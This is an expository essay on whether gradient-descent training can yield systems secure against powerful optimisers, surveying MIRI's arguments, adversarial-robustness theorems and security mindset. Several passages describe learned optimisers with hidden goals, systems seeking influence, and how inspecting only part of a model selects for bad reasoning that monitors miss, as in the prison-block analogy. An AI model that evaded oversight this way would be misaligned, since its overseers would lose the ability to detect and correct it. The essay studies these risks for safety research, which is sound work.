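# Can gradient descent produce optimisers that stay secure against powerful optimisers?

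## What would it mean for an optimiser to be secure?

Developers train nearly all of today's AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that most reduces a measured error. The resulting models can be extremely useful, but around 2018 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, looked for a replacement because they doubted that gradient descent could produce systems transparent and safe enough to rely on. Part of that doubt concerns security, meaning whether such systems could withstand a powerful search for their weak points. How justified this concern is depends a good deal on what "optimiser" and "secure" mean.

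### Gradient descent and its loss

Each step of the method follows one rule:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

Gradient descent updates a model's parameters θ by the rule θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old). The loss L measures how badly the model does. Its gradient ∇L is how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size η keeps the changes small.

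Suppose gradient descent is training a model that predicts w times x, where w is its only parameter and starts at 1. The only training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. The model predicts 2, so the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. A step size of 0.05 moves w from 1 to 1.8, which raises the prediction to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Training a large model means repeating this for billions of parameters over many thousands of steps.

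With more than one training case, the loss is an average:

L(θ) = (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)) / n

Here ℓᵢ is the error on case i. The gradient is also an average over cases, so one case in a million gets a millionth of the weight. An input that isn't in the training data gets no weight, and the model's behaviour on it is a by-product of fitting the other cases. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model can do well on average over its training distribution and still go badly wrong on very rare inputs, and that someone who chooses inputs deliberately can make the rare ones common.

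### Optimisers, their power and their objectives

An optimiser is a process that searches among options for those that score high on some objective. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches among parameter settings for those with a low loss. A chess program that compares moves is another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contrasts optimisers with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, because a person searched through possible designs beforehand. Most image classifiers are like the cap, since gradient descent optimised them but they do not search themselves. Whether a system is an optimiser in that paper's sense depends on its internal structure, so good results alone do not show that it is one.

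Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure an optimiser's strength. It ranks all possible outcomes by the optimiser's preferences and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the optimiser reached. The power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. If only one in a million random picks would do at least as well, the power is about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A reader objected in the comments that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. The objection is fair where security is concerned, because one search may reach a 20-bit target after a million tries and another after twenty, and a defender needs to know which to expect.

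Some objectives, such as checkmate, are easy to write down. Nobody can write down "a helpful answer" in the same way, so developers train a second model to predict people's judgements and let the search maximise its score. This second model is a learned objective, which scores outcomes or plans as a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law is the tendency of such a proxy to stop tracking its target when something optimises it hard.

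A system is secure if it keeps a stated property no matter who or what chooses its inputs and plans, even if a strong optimiser chooses them to break that property.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does, on average, on inputs drawn from its training distribution. A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every input in a stated set, however rare. Computer scientists have long prized worst-case guarantees. Roughgarden's *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* calls strong ones "the holy grail of algorithm design", because they certify an algorithm without any knowledge of where people will use it.

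The two can come apart almost completely. Suppose that one input in a million triggers a flaw, so that p = 0.000001, and that a tester tries N inputs at random. Each try misses with probability 1 − p, all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a system fails on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A million tests have a 63% chance, and it takes roughly three million to reach 95%. The system behaves correctly on 99.9999% of inputs, so its average-case score is close to perfect even though it fails in the worst case. Rarer failures are even harder to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion, and puts the chance that a million random tests detect a failure at just under 0.1%.

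Wide use exposes such flaws even when nobody is looking for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions a day. At a billion a day, a one-in-a-million flaw would turn up about a thousand times daily. Each query has its own probability pᵢ of producing the bad behaviour, so Jones and colleagues replace (1 − p)^N with the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). They also found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

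The forecast is useful, but only for the average case, because it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An opponent who deliberately picks queries breaks that assumption.

Random testing is also close to the weakest way to search for a flaw. If every failed try revealed which half of the remaining inputs contained the flaw, twenty tries would find it among a million. Real tests reveal less, but *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much clues can help. One of the systems tested controlled a simulated human figure and had learned to keep it standing. Random starting positions produced a fall after a median of 110,000 episodes. A search that used a model of where earlier, clumsier versions had fallen needed 33. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a random tester would have needed more episodes than the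 system's entire training. For a simulated racing car, random testing took 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the guided search took 5.

The speed-up depends on the finished system failing in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures, and Uesato and colleagues concede that their method would not suffice otherwise. If only a secret password triggered a flaw, and nearly correct guesses produced no sign of it, a searcher would be back to guessing at random.

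### Who or what does the exploiting

In the familiar case, an outside party chooses the system's inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attacker who might alter a malicious program until a malware detector classifies it as harmless, even though it still does its damage.

A system's own search can also make it fail, even without an adversary. For example, a planner's learned objective might score plans correctly except for one bad plan in a million, which it rates far above all the others. If the planner compares ten random plans, it will almost never encounter a bad one. If it compares a million, it has a 63% chance of encountering at least one and will then act on it, because it picks the top scorer, so more search makes this planner worse. Uesato and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their own tool, which searched for the starting position with the highest predicted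 chance of failure. They noted that this position might not actually have a high chance of failure, so they took the best of a random sample each time instead of the overall maximum.

The remaining possibility is a learned optimiser inside the system, meaning a trained model that itself runs a search in pursuit of an aim other than the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching the door of a maze, where every door is red. The agent may learn to search for red things instead of doors. Nobody could tell the difference in training, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent would navigate competently to the red objects.

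According to Ben Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), these last two cases set AI apart from most engineering. A bank's software has to withstand thieves, who come from outside. AI researchers are trying to build optimisers more powerful than any that now exist, so the systems they build may themselves create the pressure they have to withstand.

### What a security claim has to state

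"This model is secure" is too vague to test. Security researchers ask for a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues break down into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of security tends to be either unfalsifiable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's parameters, or change a picture so much that it shows something else, and no defence of the model's judgement would prevent either. So a claim of security has to specify the property that will hold, the inputs it covers and the attacker's resources.

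Suppose the developers of an image classifier promise that its label will not change when an attacker alters an image by a distance of at most 1.5, adding up the changes to the pixels in a specified way. An attack that needs a distance of 3 does not break this promise, though it may show that the promise has little practical value. A promise this exact also lets people measure how well the classifier resists attack. One common measure finds the worst loss that any permitted alteration can cause for each of a set of ordinary images, then averages those losses. Because it is an average, a model can score well and still fail badly on a few images. Computing the measure exactly is usually intractable, so evaluators estimate it using the strongest attacks they can devise.

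*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) lists the attacker's resources as access to the model, number of queries, computing power and time. Access ranges from "black-box", where the attacker can only send queries and read the replies, to "white-box", where the attacker also has the parameters. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the old principle in cryptography that a design should stay safe when the enemy knows how it works. Changing any of these resources changes the result, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns that attack success rates are not comparable across different threat models. Threats from within can be described by their resources too, although the literature on attacks mostly considers outsiders. The relevant resource for a planner is how many plans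 it compares, and for a learned optimiser it is how much it can compute and what it can learn about the checks on it.

Even then, people can mean different things by the claim. The strongest version is that no flaw exists anywhere in the stated set. If that is true, the attacker's resources don't matter. Establishing it takes either a proof or a check of every input, and checking every input is infeasible for almost anything interesting. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's tests have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (word pieces), so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible inputs of only ten tokens.

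A weaker version of the claim is that flaws may exist, but no attacker can find one with a feasible amount of computation. Encryption is secure in this sense because anyone could guess the right key, but guessing takes too long. For a trained network, the evidence usually consists of failed attacks, and it is only as good as the attackers who tried. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them. The claim may also stop being true, because later optimisers may be able to find flaws that today's cannot.

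The third version is that nothing in the system looks for flaws. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose remarks had prompted Pace's essay, defended this aim in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He argued that if developers never create powerful adversarial optimisation, they never need security against it. He still wanted very low rates of failure, because a chance failure could turn into adversarial optimisation and would then be hard to correct. This approach doesn't protect against outside attackers, and it may not be enough to prevent failures inside the system. According to a reply in the same thread, Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, thought that the trouble comes from extreme, loophole-finding optimisation, and that hostility is only one likely result of getting that wrong. For example, the planner that compares a million plans finds the bad plan even though no part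 of it is hostile.

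## Who claimed that gradient descent cannot be secured, and what is the argument?

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. The claim that gradient descent can't be secured comes from a comment that someone outside the project posted about a year later to explain MIRI's work. MIRI's own published objection to gradient descent was different.

### What MIRI wrote and what the comment added

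Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, signed the announcement, which other staff helped write. He describes a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would make systems transparent and easier to align with what their developers intend. He wanted these foundations to apply as broadly as gradient descent does, but wasn't trying to match its speed or ease of deployment.

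He objects that existing methods produce opaque systems. Even if researchers made major strides in robustness, he argues, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on principles like today's would be "too opaque to align in practice". He also expects training to produce systems with the wrong aims, as he says evolution did. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they pursue goals that only correlated with that, and many of them use birth control. He likewise sees reasons to doubt that training a large system to optimise for X will produce a system that itself optimises for X.

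The claim about security appears in *MIRI's Undisclosed Work and Security*, a comment under Ben Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. The commenter describes "my understanding" of research that MIRI had not published. According to the comment, MIRI believed that people probably can't find a way to stop sufficiently advanced machine learning from bringing in powerful optimisers that exploit the system, and that gradient descent "is not a feasible way to create optimisation power that ...". The commenter cites no MIRI text, so the comment is weak evidence of what MIRI's researchers thought.

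Still, the two complaints are related, because nobody can confirm that a system has no exploitable flaw without knowing how it works. But an opaque system might be secure anyway, so the commenter's complaint doesn't follow from Soares's.

### The argument in five premises

Neither text sets out the argument for the security claim step by step. Pieced together from the comment, Pace's essay and the MIRI writings they draw on, it runs roughly as follows:

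1. Powerful optimisers will act on advanced AI systems, from outside or from within.
2. Such optimisers find flaws that ordinary use and testing don't reveal.
3. Gradient descent leaves flaws of this kind in the systems it produces.
4. Patching the known flaws and inspecting the trained system don't remove the rest.
5. A different basis for optimisation could produce powerful systems without those flaws.

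The first four premises imply that systems trained by gradient descent will fail under enough pressure. The fifth serves only to justify looking for a replacement. Someone who doubts that any other basis would do better than gradient descent could accept the other premises and conclude that nobody should build such systems.

Pace's example of outside pressure is Google Search. Website owners learned to game its rankings, and as he understands it, for a while most of the main changes to the search engine were meant to make this harder. For pressure from within, he relies on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and that a system that wanted influence would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. He did not claim to know how often training would produce such a system.

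The conclusion can also be read in stronger or weaker ways, and the strongest, that gradient descent cannot produce anything secure, is false. Gradient descent would eventually teach the one-parameter model in the earlier worked example to triple every number it receives, within the limits of the computer's arithmetic, so an opponent could never find an exception. The impossibility claim therefore has to be about systems complex enough to be powerful optimisers, and neither Pace nor the commenter proves it for those.

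A more moderate reading is that ordinary training, which lowers the average loss, doesn't produce secure systems, but a modified form of training might. The commenter's phrase "not a feasible way" probably fits this reading best. It is also the easiest reading to test, because people can train systems and then try to break them.

The weakest reading of the claim is that nobody can show that a powerful trained system is secure. The system might have no flaws, but its developers couldn't know that. Soares's point about opacity directly supports this reading, and a record of failed attacks wouldn't refute it.

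### Why MIRI borrowed from computer security

The belief that optimisers find what testing misses comes from computer security, where people call this way of thinking the "security mindset". *Security Mindset* reproduces an example from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. SmartWater is a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier heard about it, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police to claim them.

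Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral gives an extreme example of a flaw that random testing misses. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a billion random tries a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might still find one.

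Amber takes this to mean the programmer has to outwit a clever enemy. Coral says this is almost right, but that the optimisation matters more than the enemy. Anything that selects for unusual states can make the program misbehave, and may search parts of the program's range that the programmer never imagined.

Coral then distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places wouldn't help much, because an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all of them.

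The better solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. It never needs to store the password, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret, and someone who steals the file has nothing that the login will accept.

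Coral would still add other protections behind the hash, since somebody might choose "password" as their password. She objects to relying on a pile of weak defences. An amateur might apply twenty home-made codes in a row, assuming that they can't all be breakable, and she thinks an intern at the US National Security Agency would break all of them in an afternoon.

The password example concerns ordinary software, so applying it to trained networks requires an inference. The hash works because an engineer noticed a dangerous assumption and changed the design to remove it. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters without anyone deciding what each is for. If the result is as opaque as Soares thinks, developers can't identify the assumptions that its good behaviour depends on and are left with ordinary paranoia. Yudkowsky's sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017),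 adds that the problem is most serious for a system so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices, whereas the builders of a simple website can look up how other people defend theirs.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope sees no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which approaches to alignment will be hard or worthwhile. He also rejects the analogy with evolution, because evolution shaped people's minds only indirectly, through genes that affect how they learn, whereas developers train the whole network directly.

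Pope's objections are mainly about whether a trained system will develop aims of its own. They don't affect Coral's arithmetic, which applies to any system that has rare bad inputs and faces someone able to search for them.

### Optimisation without an enemy

Scott Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) that extreme optimisation causes trouble even without an attacker. He begins with the number 82,000, which has only 0s and 1s as digits when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5, and asks whether any number greater than 1 has only those digits in every base from 2 to 6.

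Nobody has proved that no such number exists, but a rough estimate makes one very unlikely. At most 2ⁿ numbers with n digits in base 6 use only 0s and 1s. Each has at least n digits in base 5, and if those digits are spread evenly, each digit has a 2/5 chance of being a 0 or a 1. So the expected number of these that also use only 0s and 1s in base 5 is at most about 2ⁿ × (2/5)ⁿ = (4/5)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. People have also checked every number up to 2,000 digits without finding one. Garrabrant would rather stake the fate of the world on this evidence than accept a 1% chance of destroying it.

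He doesn't think the same standard of evidence is good enough for AI, because optimisation makes small probabilities large. If you draw one number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003% (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4). If you draw a million numbers and keep the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4, because about 32 of the million will.

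Strong optimisation can also turn a tiny error in the objective into a completely different result. For example, an optimiser might pick the number furthest from 0.499 out of a set of random numbers between 0 and 1. With ten numbers, the pick will usually be near one of the ends, with about a 51% chance of being towards the top. With ten thousand, it will almost certainly be very close to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If 0.499 is changed to 0.501, the odds with ten numbers barely change, but the pick from ten thousand will almost certainly be very close to 0.

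This is why Garrabrant thinks that AI needs mathematicians as well as scientists. Scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The second skill matters little until something searches hard enough to find the remaining 0.01%. Garrabrant wants the kind of deep formal understanding of AI that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He doesn't ask for certainty that an AI system will be safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

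A reader objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because such a number either exists or doesn't, and a superintelligence can't change that. The objection is correct. Optimisation amplifies existing flaws but doesn't create them, so the argument depends on flaws already being there. It also depends on the bell curve having no upper limit, so that more draws keep producing more extreme results. If a learned objective never misjudged any plan by more than a small amount, its favourite from a million plans would be worse than the best of them by at most twice that amount. Garrabrant's argument therefore shows why small flaws matter, but whether gradient descent leaves flaws large enough to matter is a separate, empirical question.

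### Patches and the prison

Pace argues that fixing any remaining flaws as they appear works only if people have time to respond. This is a reply to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Pace quotes as arguing in a debate that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to an AI's objective when it behaved badly. The maker of an ordinary product can repair it after it malfunctions. But by the time anyone notices a problem with an insecure government computer system, a powerful adversary is already inside and acting against its owners.

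Another response is to look inside the system for trouble before it happens. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates the difficulty with a prison whose staff send prisoners to work in its offices. The prisoners may make weapons or dig a tunnel if nobody watches them, so the staff start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The staff get more useful work from block 17, but prisoners who were planning a tunnel there dig it in block 18 instead, so the prison is no harder to escape from.

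The point applies to neural networks because developers can see every parameter but understand only part of what the parameters do. Better tools might let them reward good reasoning and punish bad reasoning in the parts they understand, while harmful reasoning continues elsewhere. Pace concludes that a small improvement in transparency can make a system more useful without making it more secure.

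In his comments on the essay, Rohin Shah added that using such tools during training could make matters worse. If developers penalise every model in which they detect bad reasoning, they select for models whose bad reasoning they can't detect. This happens even if no model knows about the inspection or tries to evade it.

Pace's analogy assumes that the prisoners already want to escape, know which block the staff are watching, and can carry on just as easily in another one. If any of these is false, watching one block does make the prison safer. The analogy also gives little reason to doubt inspection that covers everything, since the prisoners would then have nowhere to go. Pace claims only that better transparency won't *necessarily* improve security, and he thought the research under discussion seemed mostly very helpful.

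### Should anyone plan to face a powerful adversary?

Yudkowsky rejects the plan of building a hostile machine and then containing it. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), he adapts a remark of Schneier's to distinguish security against your little brother, against major governments, and against superintelligences. He thinks the last is unobtainable, and that even if people had it, they would find it very hard to tell. The first line of defence therefore has to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone.

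Yudkowsky's omnipotence test (or "Omni Test") is meant to identify designs that fail this requirement. Suppose the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, the design is already wrong, even if the AI is currently too weak to do any harm. He compares this to a space probe that would crash if all the other planets lined up, which engineers should treat as a bug without first working out whether that will ever happen.

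The closely related non-adversarial principle requires a design in which the AI and its operators never come into conflict, so that no part of the AI looks for ways to outwit them while other parts try to stop it. Yudkowsky compares a design that breaks this principle to a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a small refrigerator to cool it down again. MIRI's dialogue reduces the principle to the rule that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something, even if its designers are confident that it will find nothing.

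The dialogue also includes an example from Yudkowsky's own conversations, in which he suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it had a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power that quickly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, because the system could stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. The design would then work however fast the AI improved, as long as the stopping mechanism worked.

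In comments under Pace's essay, Shah likewise regarded securing a system against a powerful adversary as the last approach to try, and he listed several ways the need might never arise. People might find the problem too hard and agree not to build such systems, or to build only limited kinds. Powerful AI might turn out not to have explicit goals. AI might also make people more capable as it improved, so that no optimiser was ever much more powerful than they were. Researchers could align systems slightly smarter than humans, which would help to design their successors, and so on. Finally, band-aid fixes might be enough, though Shah disliked this argument because it is unclear what counts as a band-aid. He made all of this conditional on gradual progress, and said he would be much less optimistic if AI capabilities were going to jump.

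Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that MIRI didn't want a powerful adversary either. The disagreement was over how hard it would be to avoid one. On Bensinger's account, Yudkowsky thought most of the difficulty of alignment was getting AI systems not to become powerful adversarial optimisers. Developers could easily end up with far more optimisation than they intended, so Yudkowsky wanted an approach that would still work if that happened. He would not assume such accidents are rare, just as a security engineer would not assume that nobody can read the password file.

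Shah agreed that such an approach would be better, all else equal, but he expected it to take much more time and effort. Whether developers have that time is an empirical question, and he noted that delay might also do harm. He hoped that AI systems would first fail in smaller, survivable ways, which would show people what they had overlooked. He also doubted that powerful systems would pursue a simple goal to extremes, a question that is part of the wider dispute over planners and learned values.

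By the end, both sides wanted to avoid creating the adversary, but they disagreed about how likely an accident was and how much developers should give up to guard against it. Pace's essay can't settle that disagreement because it mostly covers what developers should do if powerful adversarial optimisation is present. Shah acknowledged that his hope has a weakness too, since relying on detecting adversarial optimisation before it grows requires a great deal of confidence in the detector.

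### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares took their argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lawfare describes the book as an ambitious attempt to explain Yudkowsky's pessimism, with extensive online resources that address objections. Very roughly, its argument is that machine learning would give a superintelligence alien motives, which would be fatal for everyone. On this argument, the danger comes from the system's own motives and doesn't depend on an outside attacker finding a flaw in it.

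The pessimism is also partly about people. Lawfare quotes an earlier post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". This is a forecast about what developers will manage to do, and it could be true even if gradient descent can be used safely.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. They complain that these critics have no standard argument and no single text to answer, so they treat Yudkowsky as the central figure and respond to his book with Soares. Their charge that the critics' case is unfalsifiable is fair to only some parts of it. Researchers can test whether ordinary training leaves flaws that a determined opponent can find by attacking systems that have already been trained. Until somebody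 builds a system far more capable than any person, it is much harder to test whether such a system would turn against people.

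## Why would gradient descent leave exploitable flaws?

Gradient descent changes a model's behaviour only where the training data produce a gradient. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer depends only on x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is always 0 and w₂ keeps its starting value. If that value is 5, the trained model can fit its data perfectly and still be off by 5 when someone sets x₂ to 1. A model whose w₂ started near 0 would hardly be affected by x₂, but it would have the same training loss, so the data do not favour the safer model.

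Images also contain information that networks evidently don't need, and training puts little constraint on how networks use it. In *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024) removed the faintest components or the finest detail from training images, and the resulting networks still did well on the original test images. They also added noise to test images. Noise in the coarsest components hurt networks from three different training methods about equally, but noise in the finer components affected them to very different degrees.

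A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit every training example. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias. They have mostly seen this bias as good, because it helps to explain why large networks do well on new data. But several theorems show that it can also lead to fragile networks when robust ones exist, meaning networks whose answers don't change when an input changes slightly.

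### A large margin can still be fragile

The theorems are about two-layer ReLU networks that answer yes-or-no questions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total is the answer.

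Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, had worked out where training takes such a network. Once it classifies every training example correctly, further training with a standard loss moves its parameters θ towards a candidate solution of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here N(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i and yᵢ is the correct label, +1 or −1. Training therefore tends towards small parameters that still give every example a margin of at least 1. "Candidate" means that the parameters meet the first-order conditions for a solution (the KKT conditions) but may not be optimal. The result assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

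This makes a linear classifier robust. Such a classifier decides using a single weighted sum, so the smallest weights that achieve the margin also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this guarantee fails for networks with two layers.

Vardi and colleagues consider training examples that are points in d dimensions, all at distance √d from the origin and nearly perpendicular to one another. Any two are at most 2√d apart, so no classifier can withstand changes much longer than √d. They construct a network that withstands changes proportional to √d, which is about as good as possible. They also show that every network meeting the KKT conditions is much more fragile. With m training examples and a substantial fraction of them in each class, a change of length roughly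 √(d/m) flips the network's answer on every one. If m grows in proportion to d and the examples are close enough to perpendicular, the length needed does not grow with d.

For example, suppose d is 10,000 and each training example is 100 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest, with a different coordinate for each example. The robust network has one neuron per example, with a bias that makes the neuron output zero until its coordinate passes 50. An attacker needs a change of length 50 to overturn an answer. If we remove the biases and halve the first-layer weights, every example still has a margin of exactly 1 and the parameters are smaller, so the new network is better by the standard of the minimisation problem. But now even a small increase in a coordinate activates its neuron. An attacker can take a "yes" example and raise the 5,000 "no" coordinates by 0.04 each, a change of length only 2.8.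 Each "no" neuron then lowers the output by 0.0004, and together they take it from 1 to −1.

The proof requires fewer training examples than dimensions (d) and covers fragility only on those examples. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many as d^1.5 examples and could still flip at least 92% of them with a single small change. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Getting close to the limit that the theorem describes took an extreme amount of training, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

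In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions on the data. Their examples come from k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and the training set can be much larger than d. They proved that the network will classify new examples correctly, but that a change of length about √(d/k) will flip its answer on nearly all of them. The result matters only when there are many clusters, because with two or three, √(d/k) is about as large as √d.

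Frei and colleagues also compare the network with a simpler rule that gives each new input the label of the nearest training example. When the clusters are tight, this rule is as accurate as the network, and fooling it requires changing the input by an amount proportional to √d. The data in this case therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, but training doesn't find one.

The same harmful change also works for nearly every input, except that its sign is reversed between the two labels. It depends on the cluster centres, not on the particular network, so it works on every network that this kind of training might reach. An attacker who knows roughly what the training data look like could therefore build the attack without seeing the network's parameters or querying it. In practice, researchers have similarly found single changes that fool an image classifier on many images,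 and changes that fool many separately trained networks.

### How averaging features makes a network fragile

These proofs describe where training ends up after unlimited time. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead follows gradient descent over a finite number of steps, starting from very small random weights. The data again come in clusters, and the centre of each cluster is treated as a feature.

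Each step adds a small multiple of every "yes" example that activates a "yes" neuron to that neuron's weights, and subtracts a small multiple of every "no" example that activates it. The labels do not distinguish one "yes" cluster from another, so examples from all of them are added to the same neurons' weights. Li and colleagues proved that every "yes" neuron ends up pointing in nearly the same direction as the average of the "yes" features, and likewise for "no" neurons. Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured this in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*

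To see the problem with averaging, imagine 100 features, of which 50 mean "yes" and 50 mean "no". An input consists of 10,000 numbers and contains exactly one feature, which appears as a value of 100 in that feature's own position. Call this strength 1. Leaving noise aside, and up to an overall scale, the averaging network computes

score = max(0, sum of "yes" strengths) − max(0, sum of "no" strengths)

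An input with one "yes" feature scores 1, so the answer is "yes". Suppose an attacker lowers all 50 "yes" strengths by 0.011 and raises all 50 "no" strengths by 0.011. The "yes" sum drops to 1 − 50 × 0.011 = 0.45 and the "no" sum rises to 0.55. The score is now −0.10, so the answer is "no", even though the real feature is still at 98.9% of its original strength.

The attack changes 100 of the numbers by 1.1 each, so its length is 1.1 × √100 = 11. Except for the slight weakening of the real feature, these changes would have no effect on a network that gave each feature a separate neuron that outputs zero when the feature is below half strength. An attack would need a length of at least 50 to change that network's answer.

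Random testing would practically never reveal the flaw. Li and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number, which makes the noise about 100 long, or nine times the length of the attack. But random changes mostly cancel out, so the noise typically moves each sum by only about 0.07. The attack succeeds because all its small changes push in the same direction. According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy on ordinary inputs approaches 100%, while accuracy under an attack of length proportional to √(d/k) approaches zero.

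The proof requires d to be at least of the order of k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters. Li and colleagues chose this condition to make the calculations work and don't claim it is necessary. Averaging also appeared in their experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions. They found the same pattern when they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two groups and retrained the last two layers of an image classifier.

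### How much of this is gradient descent's fault?

Gradient descent can find a robust network if the labels are more detailed. Li and colleagues proved that it learns the features separately when each example is labelled with its cluster instead of just "yes" or "no". Converting the answers back to "yes" or "no" then gives a classifier that withstands changes of size proportional to √d, which is about the best possible. In their experiments on handwritten digits and photographs, networks trained from scratch with ten labels withstood attacks better than those trained with two, even though both were tested on the same two-way question.

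Better labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that fits the detailed labels almost perfectly but fails under changes of length √(d/k). Gradient descent doesn't find that network, so in this case its implicit bias makes the result robust. Detailed labels also require somebody to know what the separate features are, which is easy for ten kinds of object and much harder for "a helpful answer".

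Another fix is to change the neurons' activation function. Min and Vidal kept gradient flow and similar clustered data but used a polynomial version of ReLU, and proved that training then produces a network that is both accurate and robust. A power might help because it shrinks weak inputs much more than strong ones. If each feature has its own neuron and the neuron cubes its input, a feature at full strength contributes 1, while 50 features at strength 0.01 contribute only 0.00005 in total.

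The variant of gradient descent also affects robustness. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and moves each parameter in proportion to it. Adam and RMSProp rescale the steps so that parameters with small gradients also move a good distance. Ma and colleagues compared the three on seven image datasets. The trained models had similar accuracy on clean images, but those trained with SGD were the most robust on all seven datasets. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, accuracy averaged over several kinds of perturbation was 71% for SGD, 55% for Adam and 53% for RMSProp.

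Ma and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. For a linear model that fits its data, the damage an attacker can do grows with the square of the weight vector's length. In a model with three inputs, they proved that the sign-based method finds a more vulnerable solution than ordinary gradient descent, though both can fit the data almost perfectly.

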